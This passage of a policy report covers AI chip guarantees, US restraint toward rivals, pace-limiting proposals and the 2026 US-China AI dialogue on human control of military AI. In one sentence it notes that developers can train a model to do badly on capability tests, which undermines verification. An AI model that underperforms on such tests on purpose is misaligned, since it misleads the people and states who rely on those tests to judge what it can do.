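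Existing chips, which lack the mechanism, are another gap. If every AI chip made after some date contained it, and the world's stock kept doubling every seven months, unprotected chips would make up half the stock after seven months and about 6% after 28 months. But those chips would still be enough to train models as good as today's. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international register of such chips, and they accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain.

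### A fixed balance or a promise of survival

Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees about the balance of power from guarantees of sovereignty. If AI raises state A's power from 60 to 90 and state B's from 40 to 50, A's share of their combined power rises, which breaks a guarantee that the balance would not change. A weaker guarantee, that A's AI will not threaten B's sovereignty or its nuclear deterrent, may still hold.

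Under the weaker guarantee, A can keep growing as long as it avoids certain capabilities, such as the ability to track all of B's submarines. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state might use the chips to prove that its AI lacks such a capability. They warn that this is still an open problem, because developers can train a model to do badly on a test and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance.

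The chips could also make shared access harder to withdraw. A developer could let its model run on protected devices in another country. That country could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Because the developer could not switch the model off, this would be closer to supplying a product than to offering access.

### Restraint by the leading state

A leader could also try to reassure its rivals without any agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI let it do so easily. The aim is to make other states less likely to start a preventive war, not to preserve the balance of power, and the United States could keep its whole lead under the proposal.

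Patell and Guest divide the options into costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal is an act that would do too much harm to a state with aggressive plans for it to be willing to take, such as making a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if its government broke it. A foreclosure guarantee makes the feared attack difficult or impossible. The measures they list include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, changing who can authorise the use of powerful AI, and building hardware that prevents AI from acquiring certain capabilities.

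AI could undermine promises that would be credible today. Suppose a government values its reputation for keeping promises at 50 and the gain from attacking its rival at 20. It will keep its promise not to attack. If AI raises the gain from attacking to 500, losing its reputation no longer deters it. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to make the promise now and wait until attacking is worthwhile. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a peaceful government may become aggressive or be replaced by one that is.

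However, partial reassurance can be enough to stop a rival from attacking. Suppose the rival would lose 1,000 if the United States destroyed it as a state, and 200 in a war certain to prevent this. It should start the war only if it thinks the chance of destruction is above 20%. For the United States to destroy it, overwhelming superiority must be possible, and the United States must achieve it and want to use it in this way. If the rival puts these chances at 80%, 70% and 50%, the overall chance is 28%, and it attacks. If restraint lowers the last figure to 30%, the overall chance falls to about 17%, and it waits.

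Restraint is therefore most useful when a rival is unsure whether America will gain overwhelming power or would use it, and much less useful when the rival is sure of both. Patell and Guest describe their options as a sketch, and some depend on technology that does not exist.

### Who would gain from a slower pace

A slowdown looks more even-handed than a treaty that assigns each country a rank. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against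 handing control of society to AI.

These proposals would affect relative positions differently. Chinese models trail American ones by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which is seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The index has no natural zero, so the gap is meaningful but the ratio of two scores is not. If each country keeps to that pace when the rules allow it, the position a year later would be:

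| Rule | Gap after one year |
|---|---|
| Only the United States pauses | China leads by 6 points |
| Nobody may exceed today's best model | None |
| Both progress at half speed | United States leads by 8 points |
| Neither trains a better model than it has now | United States leads by 8 points |

A ceiling at the level of today's best model would apply to every country, but at first it would constrain only the leader, because no other country has reached that level. Stopping the United States and China where they are would preserve the gap between them, which has the same drawback for China that the Baruch Plan had for the Soviet Union. If both countries advanced at half speed, the gap in points would also stay the same, but China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level.

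The table assumes that China's progress does not depend on copying American models. If Chinese developers mostly follow seven months behind American companies, slowing American development to half speed would shrink the gap to about 4 points.

Who gains from a slowdown also depends on what would have happened without it, as it did for Japan in 1922. Stopping both countries would protect China if the American lead was about to compound, as it does in the RAND simulations where AI improves itself, but would protect the United States if China was about to catch up through imitation. Each government may therefore reject a pause because it expects to do better without one, and if both expect that, no rule will satisfy them.

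Competition would also move to whatever the rule left out, as naval competition moved to cruisers. A limit on the computation used to train a model would not stop researchers from finding better methods, so the country with the better researchers would gain. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer limited to 100 units of computation could, after two years, train a model that would take 900 units today.

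A rule on training would not limit how many chips run the finished models either. The United States has far more computing power than China, so it could run many more copies of its models during a short pause. A long pause would give China time to build its own chip industry. If only these two countries paused, developers elsewhere could catch up.

A treaty that also capped computing power would need an agreed starting ratio, and the available measures disagree. The United States released 50 notable models in 2025 and China released 30, the same 5 to 3 ratio that the United States and Japan accepted for battleships. In computing power, Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads by about 7 to 1, while a count by the Chinese institute CAICT puts China ahead. Computing power is harder to count than ships, and even in 1921 negotiators argued over whether Japan's limit should be 60% or 70%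 of America's.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has publicly proposed limiting its pace. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On September 24, before meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. He meant that he expected no new restrictions, so relative positions can still change.

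The summit produced a plan to continue the dialogue, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and China also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China said it was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

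Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could make both countries safer without changing their relative power much, although better tests can also help developers improve their models.

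Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global rules an enormous risk.

Bessent then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's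 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that it is unclear whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. China's account of the meeting says that AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower pledge that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

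A rule requiring human approval for attacks would also disadvantage some armed forces more than others. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. If one side could act in one minute without human approval and the other in five, a rule that made both take ten would remove the first side's advantage. The rule would be very hard to verify, since an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

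On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his position in September. He gave no details about their content or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the governments set the next round of their dialogue for 27 November.

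Meanwhile, the United States was trying to slow China unilaterally. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Many of these companies had been training models in Southeast Asian data centres on Nvidia chips they could not legally buy, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. China called the new limits economic coercion. Trump and Xi were still expected to meet again in Miami in December.

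The new restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. If so, they have widened the American lead, at least for now. They also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Alibaba says it is training its next main model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. But as China makes more of its own AI chips, any hardware guarantee could rely less on American designers and Taiwanese factories and would depend more on China's willingness to install the same mechanism in its chips.
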